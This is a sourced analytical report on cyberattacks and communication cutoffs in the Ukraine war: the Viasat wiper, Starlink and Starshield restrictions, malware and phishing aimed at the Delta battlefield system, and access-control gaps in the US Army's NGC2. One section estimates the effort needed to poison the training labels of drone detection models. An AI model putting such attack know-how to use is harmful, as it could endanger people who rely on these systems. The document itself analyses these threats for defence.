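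According to Viasat's incident report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic at 03:02 UTC on 24 February, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. The intruders also sent management commands to a large number of home modems at once. These commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, the storage that holds their software, so they could no longer join the network. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

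Viasat called the commands "legitimate", which puzzled Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, researchers at the security company SentinelOne, because ordinary commands shouldn't ruin a modem. In *AcidRain* (2022), they proposed that the attackers had used the management network to push out a wiper. They had found a likely candidate, also called AcidRain, which someone in Italy had uploaded to a malware-scanning site on 15 March. The program tries every likely name for a storage device, erases or overwrites whatever it finds, and restarts the machine. This trial and error suggests that its makers either didn't know the modem well or wanted to reuse it on other equipment. Viasat later confirmed that a legitimate management command had run the destructive program.

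The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems out of the 110,000 to 120,000 on the network, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery by sending Viasat's servers more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that lost their connection got no answer when they tried to reconnect. When Viasat countered this, the attackers singled out particular terminals. Colaluca said they seemed to have specific targets in mind, but Viasat could not determine exactly which ones. The flooding continued for several weeks.

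Accounts differ on whether the modems could be repaired. The British government quoted Viasat as saying that they "cannot be repaired", while Viasat's incident report says a factory reset would restore them fully. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) quotes Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency (NSA) as saying they "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out". Unplugging and restarting the modems did not help customers on the morning of the attack. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors.

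Viasat has not fully explained the break-in either. In its 2022 report, the company blamed a misconfigured VPN appliance, but Colaluca said a year later that it still didn't know how the attackers had first gained access. It had ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and had considered whether an insider was involved.

Most of the victims were outside Ukraine. In Germany, operators lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 Enercon wind turbines, though the turbines kept turning. Viasat says that the failed modems were all on one consumer section of the network and that the government and mobile users it served directly were unaffected.

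### Who did it, and how much it hurt Ukraine's army

On 10 May 2022 the United States, Britain, the European Union and other allies blamed Russia for the Viasat attack. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* calls Russian responsibility "almost certain" and says the main target was probably the Ukrainian military. It attributes only the January attacks on Ukrainian government systems to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment* is more definite about the purpose, saying the attack was meant to hit the communications of Ukraine's armed forces.

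None of these governments published the intelligence behind its conclusion. The public technical evidence is weaker. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen had only medium confidence that AcidRain shared its development with part of VPNFilter, an older malware family that American agencies attribute to Sandworm, a GRU hacking group. The timing and obvious motive still make Russian responsibility very likely.

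The harm to Ukraine's army is more doubtful. At a press conference in March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said the attack had caused a "really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many people thought he meant military communications. In an interview that September, he said the army mainly used landlines, with satellite as a backup, so commanders could still coordinate their forces. Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* published the exchange and cited a recording of the press conference, in which Zhora never specifically mentioned the military.

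Some readers objected that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, who most need a backup when the enemy jams their radios. Russia did jam them, and a Ukrainian tank commander told The Washington Post that military communications were at times "completely paralyzed". But the article didn't mention Viasat, and someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the military had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to matter much. Mobile phones also kept working.

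Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023), who assessed the case for a European database of cyber incidents, agreed with Zhora's later account. They found that the attack succeeded technically but had limited military significance, and that Ukraine restored satellite and internet connections within two days. They also suggested the aim may have been to push Ukraine's leaders onto landlines, which ordinary weapons can cut.

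Government contracts that Reuters reviewed show that Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT, so some units probably lost a link. There is no public information on how many did or how the loss affected them. The view that the attack had a limited effect is better supported, though Zhora had reason to play down a Russian success. None of these accounts mentions a targeting or decision-support system that stopped working.

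### Starlink and its owner

After the attack, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, for help on Twitter, and Musk provided Starlink service. The network now has more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). A Starlink terminal is small enough to mount on a drone, which lets the operator control the drone and watch its video far beyond ordinary radio range. Starshield is the version SpaceX sells to governments and armed forces.

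SpaceX also decides where Starlink works. In 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk said publicly in 2023 that he had refused because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off working coverage, then corrected this to say that coverage there had never been on. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during Ukraine's Kherson offensive in late September 2022. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate.

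A technical fault can cut off Starlink just as a deliberate decision can. One Thursday night in July 2025, an internal software failure at Starlink disconnected tens of thousands of users around the world. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 22:41 that Starlink was down along the entire front, and later that it was working again by 1:05. Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*, which relayed his posts from Reuters, adds that he called for more varied means of communication. For more than two hours, without any enemy involvement, drone units along the whole front lacked a link that some of their operations depended on.

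### Shutting out Russian users

SpaceX never officially supplied Starlink to Russia, but Russian units bought terminals through grey-market dealers. By January 2026 they were mounting them on attack drones. Fedorov, by then defence minister, explained in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror* that such drones fly low, resist jamming and are controlled by an operator in real time. In response, his ministry worked with SpaceX to introduce a whitelist. Owners in Ukraine had to register their terminals, and SpaceX disconnected all the others.

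Registering a terminal under a false name doesn't easily get around the Starlink shutdown, because the network also detects the terminal's location, as Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak pointed out in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026). He added that the system automatically blocked any terminal moving faster than 70 km/h, which ruled out using Starlink on most drones. Ukraine's counterintelligence service said it had detained people whom Russia had allegedly recruited to register terminals for its troops.

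The whitelist also cut off some Ukrainian soldiers. One told reporters that some of the army's terminals had stopped working along the whole front, according to Origo's *Mindkét oldalon leállt a Starlink a fronton* (2026). In *How to complete Starlink verification*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine asked owners to allow up to 48 hours after registering.

Russian units resorted to wired internet, radio and chains of Wi-Fi relays. Ukrainian drone operators reportedly attacked soldiers putting up antennas. Russia's Defence Ministry said the disruption was limited, but Russian pro-war bloggers in touch with the front accused the military leadership of misrepresenting the situation. Ukrainian forces reportedly retook more than 200 square kilometres in the first five days, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It is uncertain how much of this land Russia had held, and DeepState,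 a Ukrainian group that maps the front, marked it as a grey zone. Stupak called the loss of Starlink one factor among several, and it is hard to establish how much ground Russia lost because of it.

### The speed limits of October and November 2026

On the night of 13–14 October, Ukrainian Starshield terminals began losing their connections when moving faster than about 160 km/h. Drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reported that nobody had warned the army and that units cancelled missions. Service partly returned within days, and on 24 October the defence ministry said the terminals again worked at speeds above 400 km/h.

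The speed limit returned in November. It affected air defence most, because Russia's jet-powered drones fly at roughly 330 to 600 km/h, according to Сега's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026). An interceptor that exceeds 160 km/h loses its link, and its operator loses the picture. If it stays below that speed, it falls almost 3 kilometres further behind the slowest of these drones every minute. One Ukrainian official said the limits had affected 10 per cent of missions on the first day, 50 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third. 24hod.sk's *Výpadky Muskovej satelitnej siete komplikujú zostreľovanie ruských dronov, SpaceX obmedzenia popiera* (2026) notes that it was unclear which missions he was counting.

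Nobody has admitted ordering the limits. Musk said in October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any speed limit was up to the military and ultimately the president. ČT24's *Zpomalit Ukrajině Starlink nařídil Musk, píše WSJ* reports that American officials and others told The Wall Street Journal that Musk had given the order himself. But according to Mediasat's *Starshield для України обмежили за наказом Білого дому* (2026), three officials told Reuters that the White House had sent the instruction to the Pentagon. Another senior official denied that Donald Trump had asked for it. The Pentagon said it had given no such order and declined to investigate.

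SpaceX's statements about November are also hard to reconcile. The company told the technology site Ars Technica that there had been "no change", according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). But Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington said the company had told Kyiv there was a technical problem, according to UNN's *Restrictions on Starshield's operation in Ukraine*. Connections stopped at almost exactly 100 miles per hour, and in particular territory, which looks very much like a setting. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October that specialists had tested terminals inside the European Union at 180 km/h (112 miles per hour) without losing the connection.

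The reasons are disputed too. Musk accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of the commercial service by using it for offensive strikes. Origo's *Zelenszkij szerint ismét akadozik a Starlink működése a fronton* (2026) reports that he also hinted that Russia might shoot down SpaceX's satellites. Ukraine's forces said the alleged offensive use was technically impossible because Starlink doesn't work over Russia, but that argument doesn't cover strikes in occupied Ukraine. The October limit came while Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Ukrainian officials suspected political pressure, but no public document proves it.

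By late November, Starlink worked normally over land that Ukraine controlled but was still limited over occupied territory. According to РБК-Украина's *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины*, which cites the BBC, Zelensky said in an interview that SpaceX had imposed the limit on a technical level but that he didn't know who had made the political decision.

### What a lost link costs, and what onboard recognition restores

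The pilot of a remotely controlled strike drone watches its video, recognises a target and steers towards it. When the link fails, the pilot loses both the picture and the controls. The drone can still hold its course by satellite navigation. If the enemy is jamming that too, the drone has to estimate its position from speed, heading and time, and an uncorrected crosswind of 5 metres per second will push it 300 metres off course in a minute.

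Onboard target recognition lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot. A vision model on the drone's processor finds the target in each camera frame, tracking software follows it between frames, and the autopilot steers to keep it in view. In the most cautious arrangement, the pilot chooses the target while the link still works and the drone flies only the last stretch alone, so jamming near the target no longer protects it. At 160 km/h, the last kilometre takes about 22 seconds.

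This helps much less if the link fails early. The drone must first get close enough for its camera to detect a target, which may require another means of navigation. An interceptor needs radar reports to find a fast drone in a large area of sky. Without a link, no aircraft can send back reconnaissance or receive an order to stop. A drone that chooses its own targets can still attack after losing contact for longer, but nobody can then check whether the vehicle it has found is an ambulance.

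When a satellite link fails, a decision-support system at headquarters still shows its map, but the positions on it become outdated. After ten minutes, a vehicle moving at 40 km/h can be more than 6 kilometres from its symbol. The positions of friendly units become outdated too, and the Atlantic Council repeats a report that Russian troops killed twelve of their own soldiers by mistake after a Starlink terminal failed. Headquarters needs another link to update the map, even if drones carry recognition software, which is why Ukraine's landlines mattered in 2022.

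### Jamming, wipers and suppliers compared

These kinds of interruption differ in what an attacker or owner must do beforehand and in what the victim can do afterwards.

| | Jamming | Wiper | Supplier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Bring a strong enough transmitter within range | Break into the operator's network and prepare malware | Change a setting |
| Speed | Immediate | About 45 minutes for the main loss of KA-SAT modems, after hours inside the network | Immediate, possibly without warning |
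| Reach | Receivers in the area the transmitter covers | Any device the intruder can send commands to, even in other countries | Whatever the owner selects, such as a region, a customer or a speed |
| Repair | The link returns when the jamming stops or the unit moves away | Weeks to reset or replace modems, or about two days to switch to other links, as in Ukraine | Quick once the owner agrees, but it took ten days in October 2026 |

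A jammer gives away its position by transmitting, so an army can find it and shell it. After a wiper attack, the operator can replace the modems and close the attackers' way in, as Viasat did when it moved the service to new infrastructure. Neither remedy works against a supplier that restricts service, because it doesn't need to break in and may be the only company with enough satellites. An army that depends on such a supplier can negotiate or pay for a second network in advance. The second network will probably be slower or have bulkier antennas, as Russia found when it lost Starlink.

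## Hacking of battlefield apps and drone software in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces share a picture of the battlefield through software called Delta, which receives reports and drone videos over Ukraine's satellite links and landlines. Russian hackers have been trying to get into Delta since at least August 2022, mainly by targeting its users' passwords and tablets. Hackers have also attacked Russia's drone suppliers, and Ukrainian groups have claimed responsibility for some of those attacks.

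### What one Delta account can reveal

Delta combines data from drones, satellites, surveillance cameras and electronic-warfare equipment into a single, regularly updated picture of the fighting, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. It also offers live video, planning tools and a mobile app that works offline. Censor.NET's *DELTA combat system successfully passes independent cybersecurity assessment* describes two parts that handle the video: Vezha, which lets several people watch and discuss a drone's footage together, and Avengers, an AI platform that automatically detects tanks and other vehicles.

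Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because a detector could find every target by marking everything in the picture.

Delta lets units see what other units have found, which makes it useful but also makes a single login worth stealing. A captured paper map shows what one headquarters knew that morning, while a working Delta account could show what many units know now, including which Russian positions they have spotted. A Russian battery commander could use it to check whether his guns had been spotted and, if so, move them before they were shelled.

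A thief with a soldier's password can log in as that soldier without breaking into Delta's servers, and can see whatever the soldier is allowed to see. If the offline app has stored part of the map, a stolen tablet could reveal that part even without a connection.

### The phishing campaigns of 2022

One of Delta's developers told The Record that in August 2022 attackers built a copy of Delta's website and captured the details of one user who tried to log in there. In November, the pro-Russian hacktivist group Joker DPR claimed to have real-time access to Delta. Hackers also took over the Instagram page of Valerii Zaluzhny, who then commanded Ukraine's armed forces, and used it to spread the claim.

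The Defence Ministry called this a psychological operation and said it had detected no unauthorised breach (Petrenko, 2022, *Defence Ministry reports new Russian psyop against Ukraine's Armed Forces*). The Record reported that the hackers had gained limited access. Some months later, the security company Recorded Future examined the group's supposed proof and concluded in *Joker DPR and the Information War* (2023) that the breach was probably much narrower than the group claimed. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that Joker DPR had most likely got into one user's account. By then, Russian media had told their audience that Russia had a back door into the whole system.

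The ministry's denial may be consistent with the theft of a single account, because someone who logs in with a real password may leave no trace that the defenders count as a breach. But if a Russian hacktivist was reading the map, the denial was too reassuring.

The best-documented campaign came to light on 17 December, when a technology centre in the Defence Ministry warned CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency team, about messages urging people to update their Delta certificates. Certificates let a device check that it has reached the genuine server, so a request to update one looks like routine security work. The attackers sent the messages through messaging apps and from a ministry employee's hacked e-mail address. The attached PDF imitated the bulletins of a police reconnaissance unit in Zaporizhzhia, according to Security Affairs.

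Links in the PDF led to files on a fake Delta site, and the files installed two programs, FateGrab and StealDeal. According to SC Media's summary of CERT-UA's findings, FateGrab copied files of certain types, and StealDeal took passwords and other data from web browsers. A soldier who had saved a Delta password in the browser would have exposed it to theft.

CERT-UA labelled the attackers UAC-0142, a name for a cluster of activity that does not attribute it to a country. Kyiv blamed Russian hackers. Ukrainian officials said they had thwarted the campaign in its preparation stage, according to The Record, but the attackers had already hijacked a ministry mailbox and sent their messages. In 2025, The Record reported that attacks on Delta were continuing.

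### Infamous Chisel

In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had caught a more ambitious operation, which it blamed on Sandworm, the hacking group in Russian military intelligence. SBU official Illia Vitiuk said some hackers had moved closer to the front to steal Ukrainian tablets, according to Michigan Public (2023).

Later that month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) backed the SBU's attribution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sandworm attacks Ukraine with Infamous Chisel malware*. The agencies named the malware Infamous Chisel and published a technical analysis of it, which the American agency CISA hosts as *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*.

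The analysis does not identify how the malware reached the devices, but it narrows the possibilities. Infamous Chisel stays on an Android device by running in place of netd, a system program that manages network connections. The malware does not make this replacement itself, and doing so requires far more control over the device than an ordinary app has. Physical access to the tablet would make that easier, which is consistent with the SBU's account of thefts near the front.

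Once installed, the fake netd starts when the device does and has full control of it. It also runs the real netd, which it has saved under a slightly different name, so the tablet keeps working normally. It collects and sends data on a schedule.

| Interval | What Infamous Chisel does |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Sends out configuration files from the device's storage and from VPN and messaging apps |
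| 1 hour 40 minutes | Starts a hidden connection through the Tor anonymity network, if none is running, so that an operator can log in remotely |
| About a day | Sends documents, photographs, map files and message databases, the list of installed apps, and everything in the folders of selected apps |
| About two days | Scans the local network for other devices and sends the results |

The selected apps included web browsers, Google's authenticator, VPN programs and some Ukrainian military software that the agencies didn't name. A VPN configuration can show how to reach a protected network, a browser may hold the password, and an authenticator generates the second code that many systems require. Sandworm was evidently trying to collect every part of a login at once, though encryption might still have protected some of the copied files. The malware also took files from apps for viewing Hikvision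 cameras, the brand that Iranian hackers later searched for around the Gulf.

The program was otherwise rather crude. The Five Eyes agencies rated its parts as low to medium in sophistication and found little effort to hide them. One component labelled its traffic as coming from a Windows computer, which would look odd on an Android tablet. The agencies suspected that Sandworm hadn't needed to hide the program better, since many Android devices have no software to detect intruders.

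The agencies confirm that the malware existed, that it targeted devices used by Ukraine's military and that Sandworm used it. Their evidence that the malware existed is very good, because they published file fingerprints and detection rules that others can check. The SBU itself is the source of the claim that it stopped the operation early enough to prevent full access to the military system, and this claim does not rule out partial access.

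Hackers also targeted soldiers' private messages. Infamous Chisel copied every file in the folders of Signal, Telegram, WhatsApp, Viber, Discord and Skype. These apps encrypt messages between phones, but that gives little protection once malware controls one of the phones. Old chats can reveal names, positions and habits that never appear in Delta. An attacker who takes over a soldier's account can also write to his comrades under his name, and some of the December phishing messages were sent through messaging apps.

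Captured equipment could in principle carry malware to the side that captures it. When a technician connects a captured drone to a computer to copy its software, malware hidden on the drone could spread to that computer.

### The artillery app and the missing howitzers

On 22 December 2016, seven years before Infamous Chisel, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had made an infected copy of an Android app written by a Ukrainian officer. The app processed targeting data for the D-30, a Soviet-era howitzer. According to Fortune's (2016) account of the claim, the hackers used the infected copy to capture artillery units' communications and location data, and used that data to attack the units. The claim became famous, but part of it did not hold up.

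To support this, CrowdStrike said that Ukraine had lost 80 per cent of its D-30s, the highest share for any artillery piece in its arsenal, and that the infected app might have contributed. It attributed the figure to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank that publishes a yearly survey of the world's armed forces, but the link it gave led to a blogger in Russian-occupied Crimea.

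The IISS disavowed the report and said CrowdStrike had never contacted it. Ukraine's Defence Ministry denied both the losses and the hacking. On 23 March 2017 CrowdStrike issued a revised version, as VOA described in *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017). It lowered the estimated losses to between 15 and 20 per cent, this time using figures the IISS had supplied, and deleted the sentence linking the app to the losses. CrowdStrike stood by its claim that Fancy Bear, a group with ties to Russian intelligence, had put malware in the app. The IISS declined to comment on that claim.

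Even a correct loss figure for the whole army would not have shown that the malware helped destroy any howitzers. For that to happen, a howitzer's crew had to install the infected copy of the app, the phone had to send a position precise enough to aim at, and Russian or separatist gunners had to receive it before the gun moved. An investigator would need to compare crews who had the infected app with similar crews who didn't. If both groups lost 18 of every 100 D-30s, the app made no difference. CrowdStrike published no such comparison, even when it believed the army had lost 80 of every 100.

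CrowdStrike had linked Russia to the hacking of the Democratic Party's computers, and its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch presented the malware in Ukraine as further evidence of Russian interference in the American election. American media widely repeated the figure for heavy losses. Ukraine's ministry had a strong reason to deny that an officer's app had led to its gunners' deaths, so its denial doesn't settle whether the malware existed.

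### Attacks on Russia's drone software

Both armies fly large numbers of drones made by DJI, a Chinese company that opposes their military use. The drones have restrictions suited to hobbyists, such as no-fly zones and limits on height and distance. They also broadcast an identification signal that detection equipment can pick up. A Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front writes modified firmware, the software built into a device, that removes these features. The firmware, called "1001", also lets a drone fly without satellite navigation, which protects it against spoofing.

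Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the group restricted access to the firmware by keeping it off the public internet. The group supplied service centres with specially prepared laptops, known as terminals, which received updates from its servers. This kept the firmware away from civilians and, mostly, from Ukrainians, but it also made more than 400 centres dependent on a few servers.

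In July 2025 someone broke into those servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and switched the servers off. The developers announced this themselves, which is unusual for a Russian military supplier, so the basic facts are fairly reliable. They told the service centres to stop using the terminals until further notice.

A subtler attacker might have left the servers running and replaced the firmware. Every drone that then passed through a service centre would have carried the attacker's code, which could have transmitted the pilot's position or shut down the motors on a chosen date. The developers at first called this extremely unlikely, and later said they had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. No outsider has confirmed this. The developers had an interest in reassuring pilots, but they also had good reason not to let them fly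 sabotaged drones.

Estimates of how much the attack hurt Russia depend on the same developers' figures. They claimed 100,000 modified drones in August 2024, 200,000 in March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, an increase of roughly 500 to 560 a day. The military analyst Sam Bendett doubted that anyone could verify an earlier claim of 90,000. If the later figures are right, a week's pause would delay up to about 3,900 drones, less than 2 per cent of those already modified. Drones in service kept their firmware, and Russian units had other ways of modifying new ones. Shakirov thought a long pause could affect operations, but neither he nor The Record could say whether it did.

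Nobody had claimed the attack when Shakirov wrote. He guessed that a Ukrainian intelligence agency was responsible, but called this speculation. His main reason was a similar case from February 2024, when an attack prevented users of COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, from updating their drone controllers. Ukraine's military intelligence agency and a hacktivist network called the IT Army of Ukraine both took credit for that attack, which was apparently a simple flood of traffic.

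Later in July 2025 the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a hacktivist group, claimed a far more destructive attack on Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian hackers paralyze operations of major Russian drone manufacturer* reported that the hackers had destroyed all the data on Gaskar's servers, including ten terabytes of backups, and passed technical documents to Ukraine's armed forces. The factory's doors supposedly locked, so employees had to use the emergency exits. The hackers published samples, including scanned passports, and predicted that thousands of drones would not reach the front.

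Gaskar admitted only an attempted attack and said work was continuing as normal, according to teiss, which added that nobody could independently verify the extent of the breach. The passports, if genuine, suggest that the hackers got in, but they don't show that production stopped. In another attack, a pro-Ukrainian group called BO Team reportedly erased a third of the case archive in Russia's national court database, according to The Record.

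### From a stolen login to a false target

The attacks on Delta's users aimed to steal information. An attacker with the same access might also add information if the stolen account had permission to, which would threaten the system's integrity as well as its secrecy.

The simplest use of a reconnaissance soldier's account would be to file a false report. An intruder could mark a rocket launcher in an empty wood, and Ukrainian officers might lose an hour sending a drone to check, or fire at the wood. An intruder with two accounts could use the second to confirm the first, so that an officer at headquarters would seem to have reports from two independent observers. Live video is a good defence against this because officers can look at the wood themselves instead of relying on the symbol.

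Altered labels would take longer to do harm but could be harder to notice. Ukraine trains its detectors on about 5 million annotated frames, most of which come from Delta. To poison 1 per cent of the archive, an intruder would have to relabel 50,000 frames. At five seconds a frame, this would take one person about 70 hours, and a script far less. But the intruder would need write access to the archive or the labelling tool, which a password stolen from a front-line soldier probably doesn't give. In its announcements, the ministry doesn't explain who labels the frames or checks the labels, so an outsider can't tell how easily a false mark in Delta would get into the training data.

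None of the incidents above is a documented case of planted reports or altered labels, though stolen access might make both possible. CERT-UA and the Five Eyes agencies described the theft of files, passwords and messages, and Joker DPR boasted of seeing the map, not of changing it. On this evidence, Russia has attacked Delta's users in war.

Wrong labels matter more as drones do more on their own. According to the ministry, models trained on this archive steer drones onto targets that an operator has picked and also let drones find their own targets in an assigned area. When a drone finds its own target, there may be nobody to notice that it has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

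### How Ukraine protects the data it shares

Ukraine now offers the archive to its allies. In March 2026 the government adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train AI models on battlefield data, as the ministry announced in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*. They train the models on Avengers Labs, a platform that the team behind Delta built.

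Britain was the first foreign country to get access to Ukraine's AI platform, Avengers Labs. The UK government announced the agreement on 24 August in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, and a month later the British defence ministry invited companies to apply for up to a dozen places. Denmark followed on 18 November, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). LB.ua reported in *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) that more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform by September, and that three products they had trained there were in use at the front.

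A company that wants to join must first pass a background check. Its owners and managers can't have ties to Russia, and the company can't own a business there, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. British firms also have to go through Ukrainian export control.

The main technical protection is that companies can't download the frames. They bring their models to the platform and train them inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Livingstone (2026) explained in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry also removes identifying details and delays releasing the data so that it doesn't endanger soldiers who are still fighting. Month-old images of a tree line are much less useful to Russian gunners than images taken the same morning.

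The platform is encrypted and runs in a commercial cloud outside Ukraine, according to a New York Times report that Головне в Україні relayed in *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п'яти мільйонів бойових відео*. Hosting it abroad puts the archive beyond the reach of most Russian missiles, a sensible precaution after Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. It also makes Ukraine depend on another foreign supplier. Companies pay no fee but must license the software they develop to Ukraine's army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*.

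Головне в Україні reports that the archive holds more than 5 million videos, but the ministry counts 5 million frames. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 56 hours of continuous film, though the ministry presumably picked them from many flights. The ministry runs the archive, so its figure is safer to use.

The ministry says an international company spent two months assessing Delta, Vezha and Avengers against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations. It didn't name the company. Meeting the requirements also doesn't rule out a breach, because a soldier can still type a password into a fake website.

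The sandbox protects the footage better than it protects the models that companies train on it. A finished model has to leave the platform to be useful, and it may end up on a drone that crashes behind Russian lines. If Russian engineers copied the model from the wreck, they could test camouflage against it.

Most of the published protections also concern secrecy and would do little about a false label already in the archive, which could affect models built by Ukrainian, British and Danish developers. Keeping companies away from the footage may make such errors harder to find, because engineers who can't see the frames can't notice a tank labelled as a lorry. The platform measures how often a finished model raises false alarms or misses a target, but if the test frames carry the same wrong labels as the training frames, a model that has learned the mistake will score well. A partner could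 guard against this by also testing its model on pictures from another source, such as its own army's exercises, with labels checked by its own staff.

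## Access control in the US Army's new command network

Someone who steals a Delta password can see whatever its owner is allowed to see, so the damage depends on how tightly the system limits each account. In September 2025 an American official found that the prototype of the US Army's new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), did not limit what each account could see. The Army says it has since dealt with the problem, and it is now extending NGC2 to more units. No public report describes an enemy breaking into the network.

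### A shared data layer for a division

The Army's older command systems each handle one job, such as artillery, logistics or airspace. NGC2 joins them through a shared data layer, alongside its transport, infrastructure and application layers (Smith, 2026, *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*). When a forward observer reports a target on a tablet, the software publishes selected parts of the report on the division artillery's map and in its firing software. An officer then sends the mission to the guns. Commanders also use AI tools on the network to recognise targets, predict supply needs and plan missions (Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). A false entry in the data layer could therefore cause errors in several programs at once.

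Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, leads the work. Its Lattice software moves data between vehicles, headquarters and the cloud, together with Foundry, a product of Palantir, which built Maven. Raft, a smaller company, supplies tools that convert data and track what is available. Lockheed Martin had been developing a different data layer with another division until the Army chose Anduril's team in June 2026 (Pomerleau, *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*, 2026). By that summer, NGC2 carried more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).

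### Accounts without limits

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo on 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the Army announced the prototype contract. It said the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access". Breaking Defense, a defence news site, obtained the memo first. The fullest account is a Reuters report by Stone (2025), *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*.

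A secure system has to establish who a user is and then decide what that user may do. Chiulli found that the prototype didn't limit what users could do. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, so someone with a supply clerk's stolen login could have opened the artillery's target list. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli's warning about insiders and "data spillage", in which secret material reaches people or machines not cleared for it.

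This flaw gets worse as a network grows. Suppose each device has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being captured during an operation, independently of the others. With 2,500 devices, roughly the number on NGC2 by May 2026, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.999^2500, or about 92 per cent. One captured device may give the enemy only a single platoon's map if each account opens just what its owner needs, but the whole division's if every account opens everything.

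It is unclear from the press accounts whether users could also change everything they could open. If they could, an intruder might have altered the map or the labels on training pictures. With read access alone, an intruder could have copied any detection model stored there.

### No record of what users did

Chiulli also found that the prototype kept no log of users' actions. A good audit log records which account did what, when and from which device, and keeps the old value when someone changes data.

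Suppose an insider changes an enemy gun's position on the map by 400 metres at 02:10, and the division shells an empty field at 02:30. In the morning, the fire order matches the map, so neither looks wrong. The shells could also have missed because the drone reported a bad position, the detection model made a mistake, or the gun drove away. An investigator could find the change in minutes if the system kept a log of edits. Without one, the investigator would need a copy of the map from before 02:10, and even a difference between the two copies would prove little, because positions on a battlefield map change all the time.

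Tampering with training data is even harder to undo. If an intruder has used a stolen account to change labels, engineers can use a log to list every label the account changed, restore the old ones and retrain the model. Without a log, they may not know which labels are false or when the intruder got in. They would have to recheck the whole archive or go back to a much older copy, and in the meantime they couldn't trust any model trained on the suspect data.

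The log also needs protection, because an intruder with enough access will try to erase it. Engineers usually send a copy to a separate machine. They can also store in each record a hash, which is a short value computed from the previous record. If anyone alters an old record, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

Fixing the prototype cannot recover logs it never kept. Nothing suggests that anyone exploited it in its first weeks, but without those logs an intrusion would be hard to find.

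### Applications the Army had not checked

The platform also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Many of those may have been harmless, since automated scanners often raise false alarms, but the Army couldn't know until someone had checked them.

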